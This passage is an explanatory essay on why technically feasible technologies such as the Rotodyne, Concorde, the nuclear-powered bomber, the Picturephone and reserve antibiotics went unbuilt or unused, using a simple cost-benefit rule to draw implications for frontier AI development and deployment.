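# Why technically feasible technologies go unbuilt and what that implies for AI

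## What does it mean for a feasible technology to go unbuilt?

The Fairey Rotodyne was a British passenger aircraft of the 1950s that took off and landed like a helicopter and cruised like an aeroplane. Small jets at the tips of its rotor blades powered takeoff; once it was moving, two propellers drove it forward and short wings carried part of its weight. Its makers meant it to fly between city centres. The only prototype first flew in November 1957, set a speed record of 190.9 miles per hour for its class in January 1959, and by May 1960 had carried almost 1,000 people without an accident. In June 1959 a minister told Parliament that British European Airways (BEA) intended to buy it, subject to specification and price, according to Hansard (1959), the official record of debates. BEA never placed a firm order. The tip jets were very loud, costs rose, and the government stopped paying in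 February 1962. By then the state had spent about £11.0 million, according to a list of cancelled projects in Hansard (1963). Museums Victoria, an Australian museum body, puts the whole project's cost at about £21 million.

Many other technologies that people knew how to make have ended the same way, were never built, or came into wide use only centuries later. The question here is whether this could happen to advanced artificial intelligence. Cost, a shortage of buyers, harmful side effects or public opposition might keep companies from building or using AI systems that are technically feasible. Or AI may be so cheap to run, so widely useful and so valuable to whoever gets it first that somebody will always go ahead. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, told the Carnegie Council that AI is not inevitable and reflects deliberate human decisions. Testing such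 a claim against history requires definitions, because the word "unbuilt" covers several different kinds of cases.

### Four outcomes

A technology is feasible if existing knowledge and engineering are enough to build it, whether or not it would be profitable. Development is the research and engineering that create the capability, and deployment is putting it to use. A feasible technology can fail to reach wide use in four ways: nobody develops it, somebody develops it but nobody deploys it, its users deploy it and later withdraw it, or it arrives long after it could have.

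Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects more than twenty candidate cases and considers what the history of technology implies for AI. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, had plans for 10-gigaton weapons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody developed them. The United States ran weather-control programmes in the Vietnam era until treaties ended them. Other technologies were long delayed. People had been weaving for some five thousand years when the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds the thread across the loom, appeared in 1733. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The Rotodyne is among the technologies that were developed but never deployed.

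Which label fits can depend on the date, so a claim that a technology "was stopped" needs to include one. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it to petrol cars. They would have counted as withdrawn in 1950 but would count as delayed today.

Technologies that nobody developed are the hardest to count. Maas argues that people remember the weapons that states built, forget the proposals that were never built, and tend to decide afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. He is probably right that the historical record contains too few of these cases. But some of the technologies on a list of unbuilt ones may not have been feasible at all. Nobody tested a 10-gigaton bomb, for example, so we don't know what would have gone wrong with it.

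### The builder's decision

A feasible technology is viable if its expected return to the builder exceeds its full cost. The Rotodyne flew for years without anyone showing that it was viable. In March 1961 the aviation minister, Peter Thorneycroft, called it the prototype "nearest in the world to being economic as a helicopter" (Hansard, 1961), but the prototype nearest to being economic may still not be economic.

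A simple rule captures the difference. A builder proceeds if

s × B − C − L > R

Here B is the total benefit the technology would bring to everyone, including the builder, and s is the share of that benefit the builder can collect. Economists call collecting this benefit value capture. C is the cost of developing, making and selling the technology. L is the expected loss from lawsuits, penalties and damage to the builder's reputation. R is the return on the best alternative use of the same money and people. All of these are expectations, formed before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

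Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology would cost 15 million to build and bring benefits of 100 million, of which the builder could collect a tenth. The builder would spend 15 million to take in 10 million, so it leaves the technology unbuilt, even though society would have gained a net 85 million. The table, in millions, changes one or two of these figures at a time.

| Case | s | B | C | L | Left for the builder | Gain to society (B − C) |
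|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.1 | 100 | 15 | 0 | −5 | 85 |
| Larger share captured | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 0 | +5 | 85 |
| Lower cost | 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 0 | +2 | 92 |
| Larger share, with liability | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 8 | −3 | 85, less any harm to outsiders |
| Larger share, weak demand | 0.2 | 60 | 15 | 0 | −3 | 45 |

Doubling s, as a strong patent might, turns a loss into a profit, but it adds nothing to society's gain because it only moves money from users to the builder. Cutting C helps both the builder and society. An L of 8 million, from lawsuits or a boycott, makes an otherwise profitable project lose money. Weak demand lowers B when few people want the product, and lowers s when many people want it but cannot pay. Even a profitable project may go unbuilt, because the builder will pass over one that leaves 2 million if the same engineers could earn 3 million on other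 work.

Some technologies are better left unbuilt. If C were 120 million in the first row, society would lose 20 million by building the technology, and no patent or liability policy could make the project worthwhile.

C includes only money that the builder has not yet spent. By February 1962 the government's £11.0 million had already been spent, so C was the further £9 million that Westland, which had taken over Fairey, estimated it would have to put in to get the Rotodyne into production. Westland gave up the project. This is an example of abandonment, which means stopping work on a technology, or withdrawing it, after effort has gone into it.

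### How much builders capture

The invented share of a tenth is plausible. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) used data on American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001 to estimate that innovators at first keep 7 per cent of the savings from their innovations. If an innovation cuts the cost of making a product from 10 dollars to 8, the innovator charges 8.14 dollars and buyers save the other 1.86. Imitators and better products then reduce the innovator's share. Nordhaus assumed a decay rate of 20 per cent a year, which shrinks the 7 per cent to about 2.6 per cent after five years. Economists' estimates of this rate run from 10 to 25 per cent. Together, his two figures imply that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gain, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). The share varies widely between industries.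 Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of the value of a new medicine, while nobody can charge much for a better method of forecasting the weather once it is public.

Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent differs from s, however, because it includes only profit above a normal return on the investment, while s × B must also cover the investment itself. In the second row of the table, the builder collects 20 million but has 5 million left after costs, and the 5 million is closer to what Nordhaus measured.

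Studies of single innovations also show this gap. *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1977) compared what firms earned on their innovations with what society earned. Mansfield's later *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reported that the median return across the 17 innovations, most of them routine, was 25 per cent to the firm and 56 per cent to society. Imitation explains part of the difference. In a separate sample of 48 new products, legally copying a product cost on average about 65 per cent of what the original had cost, and competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

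Firms had carried out every innovation in these samples, so the figures cannot show directly what went unbuilt, but there is a strong hint in them that some unbuilt innovations would have benefited society. Mansfield pointed out in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* that a substantial number of the 1977 innovations earned their firms little or lost money, yet the return to society on these was often very high. With better foresight, the firms would have skipped them. The gap between social and private returns also tended to be wider for important innovations and for those that competitors could copy cheaply, although this finding rests on only about 20 cases, and Mansfield called the whole body of estimates "very frail reeds" for policy.

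A later estimate, reported by the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2020), is meant to include the benefits that spread to other firms. It puts the return to society at 4 to 20 dollars for each dollar spent on innovation. To break even, a builder would have to capture a quarter of the benefit at the lower figure and a twentieth at the higher one.

### Externalities, substitutes and learning curves

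An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision. The Rotodyne's noise was one, because people living near a city heliport would have heard every landing, whether or not they ever bought a ticket. Such harm immediately reduces society's gain, but it reduces the builder's gain only through something like a lawsuit, a fine, a noise limit or a customer's fear of complaints. The harm done and the builder's loss can therefore differ greatly. A factory that does 30 million of damage and pays for none of it has an L of zero, while a firm that has done almost no harm can still lose a large sum to a scandal. Benefits can also go to people other than the builder. Hansard records that the minister who gave Parliament the list of cancelled aircraft in 1963 warned against treating the sums as a loss, because later projects had drawn on the knowledge gained.

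A substitute is another way of getting much the same result at a similar price. It limits what the builder can charge and shrinks B, because B counts only the improvement over what people would have used instead. BEA had a substitute in mind. *Closed Circuit*, a 1962 commentary in The Spectator, noted that the airline's "hankerings for an American helicopter" became public in the month the Rotodyne was cancelled.

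The learning curve is the tendency of unit cost to fall by a constant fraction each time cumulative output doubles. If the fraction is 20 per cent and the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the 1,024th about 11. Products that sell therefore get cheaper, but a product that is too expensive for its first customers may stay expensive for good, because nobody buys the units that would have brought the price down. Fairey built only one Rotodyne, so nobody knows what the hundredth would have cost.

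These causes usually occur together. Smithsonian Magazine's *Dreams of Downtown Airports* lists rotor noise, fuselage vibration and cost as the reasons for scrapping the aircraft, and Key.Aero's *Killed off before its time, or an inevitable end?* adds that the Treasury and the Royal Air Force opposed it. The engineers had meanwhile cut the noise at 600 feet from 113 decibels to 96, which was quieter than a London Underground train. That reduction might have been enough to save the aircraft if its engine had been cheaper or it had faced no American rival.

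### Restraint

BEA's chairman, Sholto Douglas, said that the airline would not buy an aircraft it could not operate because of noise. He was acting in the airline's interest, and the benefit to neighbours was incidental. Restraint, by contrast, means choosing, because of harm to others, ethics or law, not to build or use a technology that would benefit the decision-maker. In terms of the rule, the left side exceeds R and the builder still declines.

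AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, makes nearly the same distinction. It uses the name "resisted technological temptations" only for cases in which people gave up a large gain because of ethical concerns or risks that did not threaten them directly. The group has investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It lists other missed opportunities separately, including the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI research and interest in it fell sharply.

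Maas uses the word more loosely, for any decision to hold back indefinitely. His cases include French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among officials, and nuclear-powered aircraft, which cost too much. The length of his list is therefore poor evidence of how often people forgo a technology that would have benefited them. He grants that motives are hard to establish, and he finds real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases".

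Whether a decision counts as restraint also depends on who made it. A company that obeys a ban because the fines would ruin it is acting in its own interest, since the fines are part of L. The legislators who passed the ban may have exercised restraint, because they gave up the jobs and tax revenue.

### Frontier AI models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. It is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or more of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward useful answers. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for all of it before the model has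 any customers. Running the trained model does not change its parameters. The computing cost of running it on a task, called its inference cost, is tiny compared with the cost of training but recurs with every task. The developer can copy the model onto more machines without training it again.

The builder therefore faces the decision twice. Before training, C includes the whole training run. Afterwards that money has been spent, so a developer deciding whether to deploy the model, either by selling access to it or by using it inside the company, has to weigh only the cost of running and supporting it, the expected liability, and what the same chips could earn on other work.

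## When does cost keep a working technology out of use?

British Airways and Air France flew Concorde, a supersonic airliner, from 1976 to 2003. Like the owner of an AI model that is already trained, they had little more than running costs to cover, because their governments had paid to develop Concorde and the airlines got their aircraft for far less than they cost to build. Both airlines still lost money on Concorde in nearly every one of the first five years, even without counting what they paid for the aircraft.

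Concorde did what its designers had promised. It cruised at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, and halved the flight time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde* (2026). It flew for 27 years but never became commercially viable.

### Three government programmes

By the early 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had supersonic fighters, and a supersonic airliner looked like the next step, but it would be much harder to build. As late as 1963 no aircraft had spent more than an hour at Mach 2. An airliner would have to fly that fast for hours at a time and last about 30,000 flying hours, five times as long as a military jet.

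A British government committee concluded in 1959 that a supersonic airliner was feasible and that the world might buy 150 to 500 of them. Flying in one would cost more at first, but the committee expected advances in aerospace technology to gradually eliminate the difference. In 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build the aircraft together, at an estimated cost of £150–170 million. By 1973 the cost was about five times that. Britain wanted to leave, but the treaty had no exit clause, and France could have sued for hundreds of millions at the international court in The Hague. The treaty added a cost to stopping, which is normally zero under the builder's rule.

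Concorde's British manufacturer was still forecasting a market of up to 250 aircraft at the end of the 1960s, and at one point airlines held options on more than 100. Almost all of those airlines backed out. Fourteen Concordes entered service, all with the national airlines of the two countries that had paid for their development. In 1979 the two governments gave up looking for buyers, closed the assembly lines and destroyed the tooling.

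The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. Its designers worked in a planned economy and at first did not have to worry about the cost per seat. The early version's engines needed afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, throughout the cruise as well as at takeoff, so it could fly only about 1,600 miles, compared with Concorde's 4,000. The cabin was so loud that passengers wrote each other notes. The state airline, Aeroflot, had given up the aircraft by 1983, and the airline's director of operations later said the plane had become too expensive to run.

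President Kennedy announced an American programme to build a supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings swung back in flight. The design grew too heavy to cross the Atlantic, and in 1968 Boeing switched to one with fixed wings. Boeing was meanwhile paying the entire cost of developing the 747, a large subsonic jet, but objected to paying even a quarter of the cost of the supersonic aircraft, which is good evidence that it expected the 747 to earn more. Congress ended the funding in 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million and Boeing had built a wooden mock-up.

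### Why speed costs so much

Air ahead of a supersonic aircraft cannot move out of the way in time, so pressure builds up into shock waves. Creating these waves takes energy, which adds drag. A thin body and narrow, swept-back wings reduce the drag, but wings of that shape lift poorly at the low speeds of takeoff and landing.

The engines pose the same conflict. Subsonic airliners use high-bypass turbofans, which are economical and fairly quiet because a large fan pushes most of the air around the engine's core at moderate speed. Above the speed of sound a turbojet works better, but it is loud because it sends all of its air through the core and expels it in a fast, narrow jet. Concorde's engineers spent millions trying to quieten its engines, and found that any suppressor would increase fuel use and reduce range too much to be worth fitting.

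Supersonic travel takes about five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic travel, and the weight of that fuel reduces how many paying passengers and how much cargo an aircraft can carry. Passengers and cargo made up about 6 per cent of Concorde's total weight, against 20 per cent for a 747. If the structure or the fuel had grown by 1 per cent of total weight, Concorde would have lost a sixth of its payload and a 747 only a twentieth. With 2 per cent less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic. Development was also expensive because small errors mattered so much. Concorde went through more than 5,000 hours of flight testing, over three times as much as the 747.

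### How many passengers would pay

Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and to operate, and it carried about a quarter as many people. It therefore cost about eight times as much per seat to buy. The operating cost per seat for a trip was also about eight times as high if the doubled operating cost is per trip, or about four times as high if it is per hour in the air, because Concorde made the trip in half the time.

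A passenger gains from the faster flight if

v × h > F₁ − F₀

where v is what an hour is worth to the passenger, h is the number of hours saved, F₁ is the supersonic fare and F₀ the ordinary one. Suppose, with invented fares, that an ordinary ticket costs 500 dollars and the supersonic one four times as much, and that the fast flight saves three and a half hours. The passenger must value an hour at about 430 dollars. At eight times the fare, the figure is 1,000 dollars.

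Some people do value their time that highly, but they filled very few aircraft. British Airways had expected to fly each Concorde for 7.5 hours a day and managed 2.6. Only the London–New York route made money. The fourteen aircraft together had about as many seats as three or four 747s, yet the New York flights were still hard to fill in 2003. British Airways eventually reported a profit after dropping nearly all the other routes, raising fares and cutting overheads. Raising fares would have been a mistake if most customers had been close to switching, so the few who remained must have wanted speed very much. The reported profit excluded the cost of developing and buying the aircraft.

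A fleet that small was also hard to sustain if one airline withdrew. An Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001, and Air France decided to stop flying the plane. British Airways would then have had to pay nearly twice as much for maintenance and spare parts, so it stopped as well.

### Separating cost from the sonic boom

Concorde's other problem, which many people remember as the cause of its failure, was the sonic boom heard when its shock waves reached the ground. The boom was an externality like the Rotodyne's noise, but it spread along the whole route. After American test flights over St Louis in the early 1960s, 90 per cent of the residents interviewed felt that the booms interfered with them in some way, and 35 per cent found them annoying. In Oklahoma City in 1964, 27 per cent said they could not accept repeated booms. The Federal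 Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil flying, banned supersonic civil flight over land in 1973. The FAA later wrote in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that it had meant to protect people from booms, not to forbid speed as such, and that researchers at the time could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept.

The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but it does not explain why Concorde lost money on routes over water, where the ban did not apply. It also does not explain why the Tu-144 failed in a country where public complaints counted for little, although the Tu-144 was also a worse aircraft. The ban did not end the American project either. By the time Congress voted, Boeing had told the government that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production.

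Noise had helped bring Boeing to that point, however. In late 1969 the government told the company to meet an airport noise limit 12 decibels lower than before, which would have required a heavier engine and wing. The aircraft would then have weighed 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carried two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Because the noise rule would have made the aircraft more expensive to build, the effects of noise and cost cannot be fully separated. High running costs would probably have kept supersonic travel a luxury anyway, and the ban and the noise limits also restricted where airlines could sell it.

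An American research programme of the 1990s came close to testing whether cost alone would keep supersonic airliners out of use, without the sonic boom as an obstacle. NASA, Boeing and other companies worked on technology for a 300-seat, Mach 2.4 airliner that would fly supersonically only over the sea. They struggled to match the seat costs of ordinary jets in 2000, as the airliner would have to do. It could meet the airport noise limits in force when the programme began, but not those likely to apply by the time an airliner was ready. Ordinary jets had become quieter, and since 1994 FAA policy had required new supersonic airliners to be no noisier for people near airports than newly certified subsonic ones. The programme ended in 1999.

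### Supersonic flight in 2026

The FAA proposed lifting the ban on 2 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). The rule would let an operator fly faster than sound over land if it kept the jump in air pressure at the surface within 0.11 pounds per square foot, showed the agency how it would keep to that limit, and followed any conditions the agency set.

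One way to meet the limit is Mach cutoff. At the right height and speed, and in the right weather, the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground, so people below hear at most a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. The technique works only within a limited range of speeds and heights, so the rule would not let an airliner cross America as fast as it can cross an ocean. The FAA also does not expect any manufacturer to apply for certification based on this rule alone, because a later rule will set limits on takeoff and landing noise. A presidential order set a deadline of June 2027 for the final noise standards.

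Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 people at Mach 1.7. Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 130 orders and pre-orders and nearly $1 billion in investment. The orders prove little, since airlines once held options on more than 100 Concordes. The three big makers of jet engines, who would share the risk, have been warier. None of them would build an engine for Overture, so Boom is developing its own.

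Boom is paying for that engine by also building a gas turbine for AI data centres around the same core. Aerospace America, an industry magazine, reports $1.2 billion in turbine orders. Blake Scholl, Boom's founder, says the profits will pay for the airliner, and the company says running the turbines will produce data on the engine's reliability. Boom had fired a prototype of the core for the first time by 23 November 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*.

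Boom's turbine is supposed to fund its Overture airliner but may end up competing with it, because the turbine is also a very good use of the company's money and engineers. Boom had aimed to deliver the first Overture aircraft in 2029. Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, which has ordered the aircraft, said in October, "It's not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

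The abandonment of supersonic passenger flight in 2003 was therefore not permanent, in that engineers and investors have returned and the law may soon allow more routes. But nobody will know whether the original cost problem has gone until an airline has flown Overture with paying passengers and calculated what it cost to operate.

### The nuclear-powered bomber

The United States gave up on a nuclear-powered bomber after fifteen years of work, even though armed forces don't need revenue from customers and will pay a great deal for something no enemy has. The bomber was attractive because a reactor could keep it in the air far longer than a tank of fuel could. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the programme in 1963 and put its cost from 1946 to 1961 at about $1,040 million.

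Engineers pursued two designs. In General Electric's, air passed through the reactor, which heated it in place of burning fuel, and then left through the exhaust. In Pratt & Whitney's, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor through an exchanger to a second loop, which warmed the air in the engine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft* (1950) found "moderately good grounds" for believing that even a supersonic aircraft could fly on nuclear power. By 1961 turbojets had run on reactor heat on the ground, and a converted bomber had carried a working reactor in flight so that engineers could study the shielding. But no aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype.

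Protecting a crew from a reactor's neutrons and gamma rays takes thick, heavy shielding. A heavier aircraft needs a more powerful reactor, which in turn needs more shielding. Power Magazine estimates that the bomber would have needed a runway more than four miles long. A crash could have scattered radioactive material, and the magazine argues that the authorities would therefore never have let the aircraft come down on land.

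Meanwhile the alternatives improved. In 1949 an American bomber flew round the world without landing by refueling from tanker aircraft, and in 1957 three B-52s did it in about 45 hours. The Atlas missile, which could reach another continent in about half an hour and had no crew to shield, entered service in 1959. According to GAO, the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor, had warned after a change of plan in the mid-1950s that it would be deplorable to develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then learn that the military had no requirement for it.

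Kennedy (1961) cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, which also said he had ordered a reappraisal of the country's whole defence strategy. He wrote that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that the first experimental flight alone would cost at least another billion dollars. A 1948 study had predicted success in 15 to 20 years for $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the programme. By 1961 the government had spent about half of that and needed to spend at least as much again. Costs had roughly followed the forecast, but the aircraft had become less valuable.

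A rival explanation is that continual reviews and changes of direction doomed the project, as Aviation Week (1963) reported. The GAO audit does describe considerable waste, including about $17 million of facilities that the programme barely or never used. But GAO did not examine whether the changes of direction were justified, and it traced them to competition from other defence programmes, whose progress kept changing how important the bomber seemed. Better management might have produced a flying aircraft, but it would still have had to compete with missiles.

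In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas cites both cost and concern about risk as reasons for dropping nuclear aircraft. The danger of a crash did make the bomber less useful, but the reasons Kennedy gave, as quoted in Time, were usefulness and cost.

### When the rival improves too

The British committee of 1959 correctly predicted that aerospace technology would advance, but it did not foresee how much of the advance would benefit ordinary jets instead of supersonic ones. High-bypass turbofans made ordinary jets cheaper and quieter, but a supersonic aircraft could not make good use of them. The 747 spread the cost of a flight over several hundred seats. Then the oil crisis of the 1970s raised the price of fuel, which hurt supersonic aircraft most because they burned the most fuel.

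A technology can therefore improve a great deal without becoming more competitive, if its rival improves too. Suppose, again with invented fares, that a supersonic ticket costs 2,100 dollars and an ordinary one 1,050. The extra 1,050 dollars saves three and a half hours, at 300 dollars an hour. Engineers then cut the supersonic fare by a third, to 1,400, while the ordinary fare falls to 350. Each hour saved still costs 300 dollars. If the supersonic fare had fallen by only a tenth, each hour would cost 440. Forecasts that compare a future technology with today's rival leave out the rival's improvement, whether the rival is a jet or, for an AI system, an older and cheaper model.

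Cheaper fuel would have helped Concorde. If fuel costs $100 per passenger on an ordinary airliner and $600 on a supersonic one, halving the fuel price narrows the gap from $500 to $250. More ocean routes might have been profitable. But Concorde also needed about twice as much maintenance as other airliners, and cheaper fuel would not have lowered its purchase price per seat.

A larger market would have done more to reduce the cost of each Concorde. Development spending of around £800 million comes to £57 million per aircraft when spread over fourteen, but £4 million when spread over 200. If production costs had fallen by 20 per cent with each doubling of output, the 200th aircraft would have cost about 42 per cent as much to build as the fourteenth. Boom's case rests partly on having a larger market, since there are far more air travellers than in 1976 and the company forecasts more than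 600 profitable routes.

Continued subsidy could have kept Concorde flying for as long as taxpayers tolerated it. Subsidies can have a more lasting effect when they pay for enough production to bring the cost down until the product sells unaided, as they did for solar panels. That works when most of the cost is in manufacturing. Much of Concorde's cost was in flying it, and building more of the aircraft would not have reduced their drag.

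## When is there too little demand, or no buyer who can pay?

A small group of passengers wanted Concorde enough to pay several times the ordinary fare. Some other products worked just as well but found almost no customers. Weak demand can mean that people do not want the product, or that they want it only if other people already have it, as with a telephone. It can also mean that people need the product but its builder cannot collect enough money to stay in business. Lower costs help with only some of these problems.

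### The Picturephone

In 1964 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, opened booths for video calls in New York, Chicago and Washington. Three minutes cost between $16 and $27, and *Before FaceTime* (Miller, 2017) points out that the person at the other end had to go to a booth too. Customers made 71 calls in the first six months and none in the last year, according to Flashbak, a popular history site. AT&T closed the booths in 1970.

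That summer the company began renting out a version for offices and homes, the Picturephone Mod II. The head of the aluminium company Alcoa and the mayor of Pittsburgh made the first call on 30 June, and service started the next day at eight Pittsburgh companies. New York was supposed to start at the same time but dropped out because its network was not good enough, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020). Installation cost $150, and customers then paid $160 a month (more than $1,000 in 2020 money) for 30 minutes of calls. That is $5.33 a minute, the same rate as the cheapest call from a booth.

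The price was partly due to the wiring, because each set needed three pairs of wires to the exchange instead of the one pair an ordinary telephone used, with an amplifier every mile. AT&T promised long-distance service but did not offer it at first. Company officials nevertheless expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*.

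A year after the Picturephone's launch, there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh. By July 1974 there were five, according to an AT&T account quoted in BizTech Magazine (2017). Engadget reports that about 450 sets were in use by 1973, less than half of one per cent of the forecast for 1975. BizTech Magazine also cites an estimate that AT&T spent $500 million on research and development for the Picturephone between 1966 and 1973, which is more than $1 million for each of the 450 sets.

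### Nobody to call

A video telephone is useless to someone who has the only one. Economists use the term network effect for cases where a product becomes more valuable to each user as other people get it. Ignoring any other use for the set, a person gains from subscribing if

b × m > p

where m is the number of people the subscriber would like to see and who also have a set, b is what it is worth each month to be able to see one of them, and p is the monthly price. Suppose, with an invented figure, that b is 4 dollars. At $160 a month, a subscriber needs more than 40 such people. With 33 sets in the whole of Pittsburgh, nobody there could have called more than 32 others, whether they wanted to see them or not.

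If 50 friends had all subscribed on the same day, each would have had 49 people to call and a good reason to stay. But none had a reason to subscribe first. When some subscribers gave up, the service became less useful to those who remained, so a small network tends to shrink.

A builder can sometimes solve this by selling to whole groups at once, so it was sensible for AT&T to start with companies, which could buy several sets for their staff. But colleagues in the same building could easily meet in person. The Picturephone would have been most useful for seeing colleagues in other cities, and it had no long-distance service.

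Most people may also not have wanted to be seen. Big Think describes a newspaper story from the time about the worry that people would have to be dressed and shaved from six in the morning until midnight in case somebody called. The booths offer some evidence for this, because hardly anybody used them even though callers didn't have to buy a set or know anyone who owned one. But the booths were expensive to use and both people had to travel to one, so their low use doesn't show how many people would have liked cheap, easy video calls.

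AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, which worked over a single ordinary telephone line, so it needed no new network. It cost $1,499, less than ten months' rent for a Picturephone even before allowing for inflation. AT&T cut the price by $500 the next year and had given up by 1995, according to Digital Trends. Squeezing the video into one line had made the picture and sound poor, which may be enough to explain the failure. But two people who wanted to see each other also had to buy a pair of the phones for nearly $3,000, and could do little else with them.

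Video calls finally became common on computers and smartphones. AT&T had admitted in a 1970 advertisement that building a new kind of network would be a lot of work (Alvino Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*). The makers of Skype, FaceTime and Zoom did not have to build one. Their users had already bought a screen, a camera and an internet connection for other purposes, so p was close to zero and having one relative abroad was reason enough to start. Many of the people they wanted to see had the equipment too.

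The success of these services shows that any dislike of being seen was not strong enough to stop people from using a free and convenient product. It does not prove that a cheap Picturephone would have sold in 1970, because habits may also have changed since then.

### Antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve

A new antibiotic can fail commercially even when everyone agrees that it is needed. Each time doctors use an antibiotic, it kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply. Doctors therefore treat most infections with older drugs, which are cheap and usually work, and save a good new one for patients whom the older drugs cannot help. They have even more reason to save a drug that is especially valuable against resistant bacteria. This is sensible medicine, but it means that the company sells very little of the new drug.

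An antibiotic held in reserve, like a fire station, benefits many people who never use it, because they might need it one day. But hospitals normally pay only for the doses they use, so the company collects almost nothing for that protection. In the builder's rule, B is large and s, the share the builder captures, is tiny. Patents also run for twenty years from the application, and clinical trials use up a good part of that time. If resistance spreads slowly, doctors may need the drug most after the patent has expired and other companies can copy it.

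Achaogen, a California company, spent 15 years developing antibiotics against resistant bacteria. Its main target was a group of these bacteria called CRE, which can kill up to half of the people they infect, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Antibiotics aren't profitable enough for Big Pharma to make more*. In June 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the company's drug plazomicin for complicated urinary tract infections. An investment bank had once predicted peak sales of $500 million a year. The drug launched in July and brought in $800,000 by the end of December, according to BioCentury's *Achaogen files for bankruptcy amid continued headwinds for antibiotic developers*.

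Achaogen lost $186 million in 2018, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reports, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. It then sold its laboratory equipment and the worldwide rights to plazomicin for $16 million, according to a news report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2019). The price is a poor guide to the drug's worth because a bankrupt seller is desperate, but no buyer thought sales anywhere near $500 million a year were likely enough to justify paying much more.

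Some of Achaogen's trouble was specific to the company. The loss covered the whole company, which had other drugs in development, and six months is a short time to judge a launch. The FDA had also declined to approve plazomicin for bloodstream infections, an approval that would have given it more patients. But even sales ten times higher would have come to only about $16 million a year, less than a tenth of the company's 2018 loss.

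Research grants had not solved the problem either. Achaogen had support from BARDA, a US government agency that funds medical defences against emergencies, from CARB-X, a partnership that funds antibiotic research, and from the Gates Foundation. Such funding lowers C, the cost of developing a drug, but most of that cost had already been incurred by the time the drug was approved. Achaogen still could not sell enough of the drug to cover the cost of making and marketing it.

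### Paying for availability

GlobalData's *Achaogen's bankruptcy is a signal to delink antibiotics revenue from sales volume* (2019) took up an idea many specialists favour, separating what a company earns from how much it sells. A health service pays a fixed annual subscription to have the drug available, however few patients take it.

Suppose a company needs $100 million a year to keep an antibiotic on the market, and 2,000 patients a year need the drug. (Both figures are invented.) If hospitals pay by the dose, the company has to charge $50,000 per patient or find more patients. At that price hospitals will avoid the drug where they can, and finding more patients means encouraging wide use, which breeds resistance. If the company instead receives a fixed fee of $100 million a year, it earns the same whether doctors treat 200 people or 20,000, so it has no reason to push sales.

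England's health service began paying this way in 2022, with fees of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics. In 2024 the government made the trial a standing scheme for the whole United Kingdom and raised the maximum to £20 million. The new maximum is much more than plazomicin earned, but it would have covered only about a seventh of Achaogen's 2018 loss, so a company in that position would need similar payments from several countries. Support from the United States would matter most because it is the biggest market for medicines. Members of Congress first proposed subscription contracts in 2020 in a bill called the PASTEUR Act, and later versions offered $750 million to $3 billion per drug. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2024.

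A subscription requires the buyer to decide what a drug is worth before many people have used it. If the fee is too low, companies will not develop the drug, and if it is too high, taxpayers could spend a great deal on an antibiotic that turns out to be little better than existing ones. Paying by the dose avoids that risk because nobody has to buy a useless drug, but it also pays the company nothing for a useful drug that goes unused.

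### LYMErix

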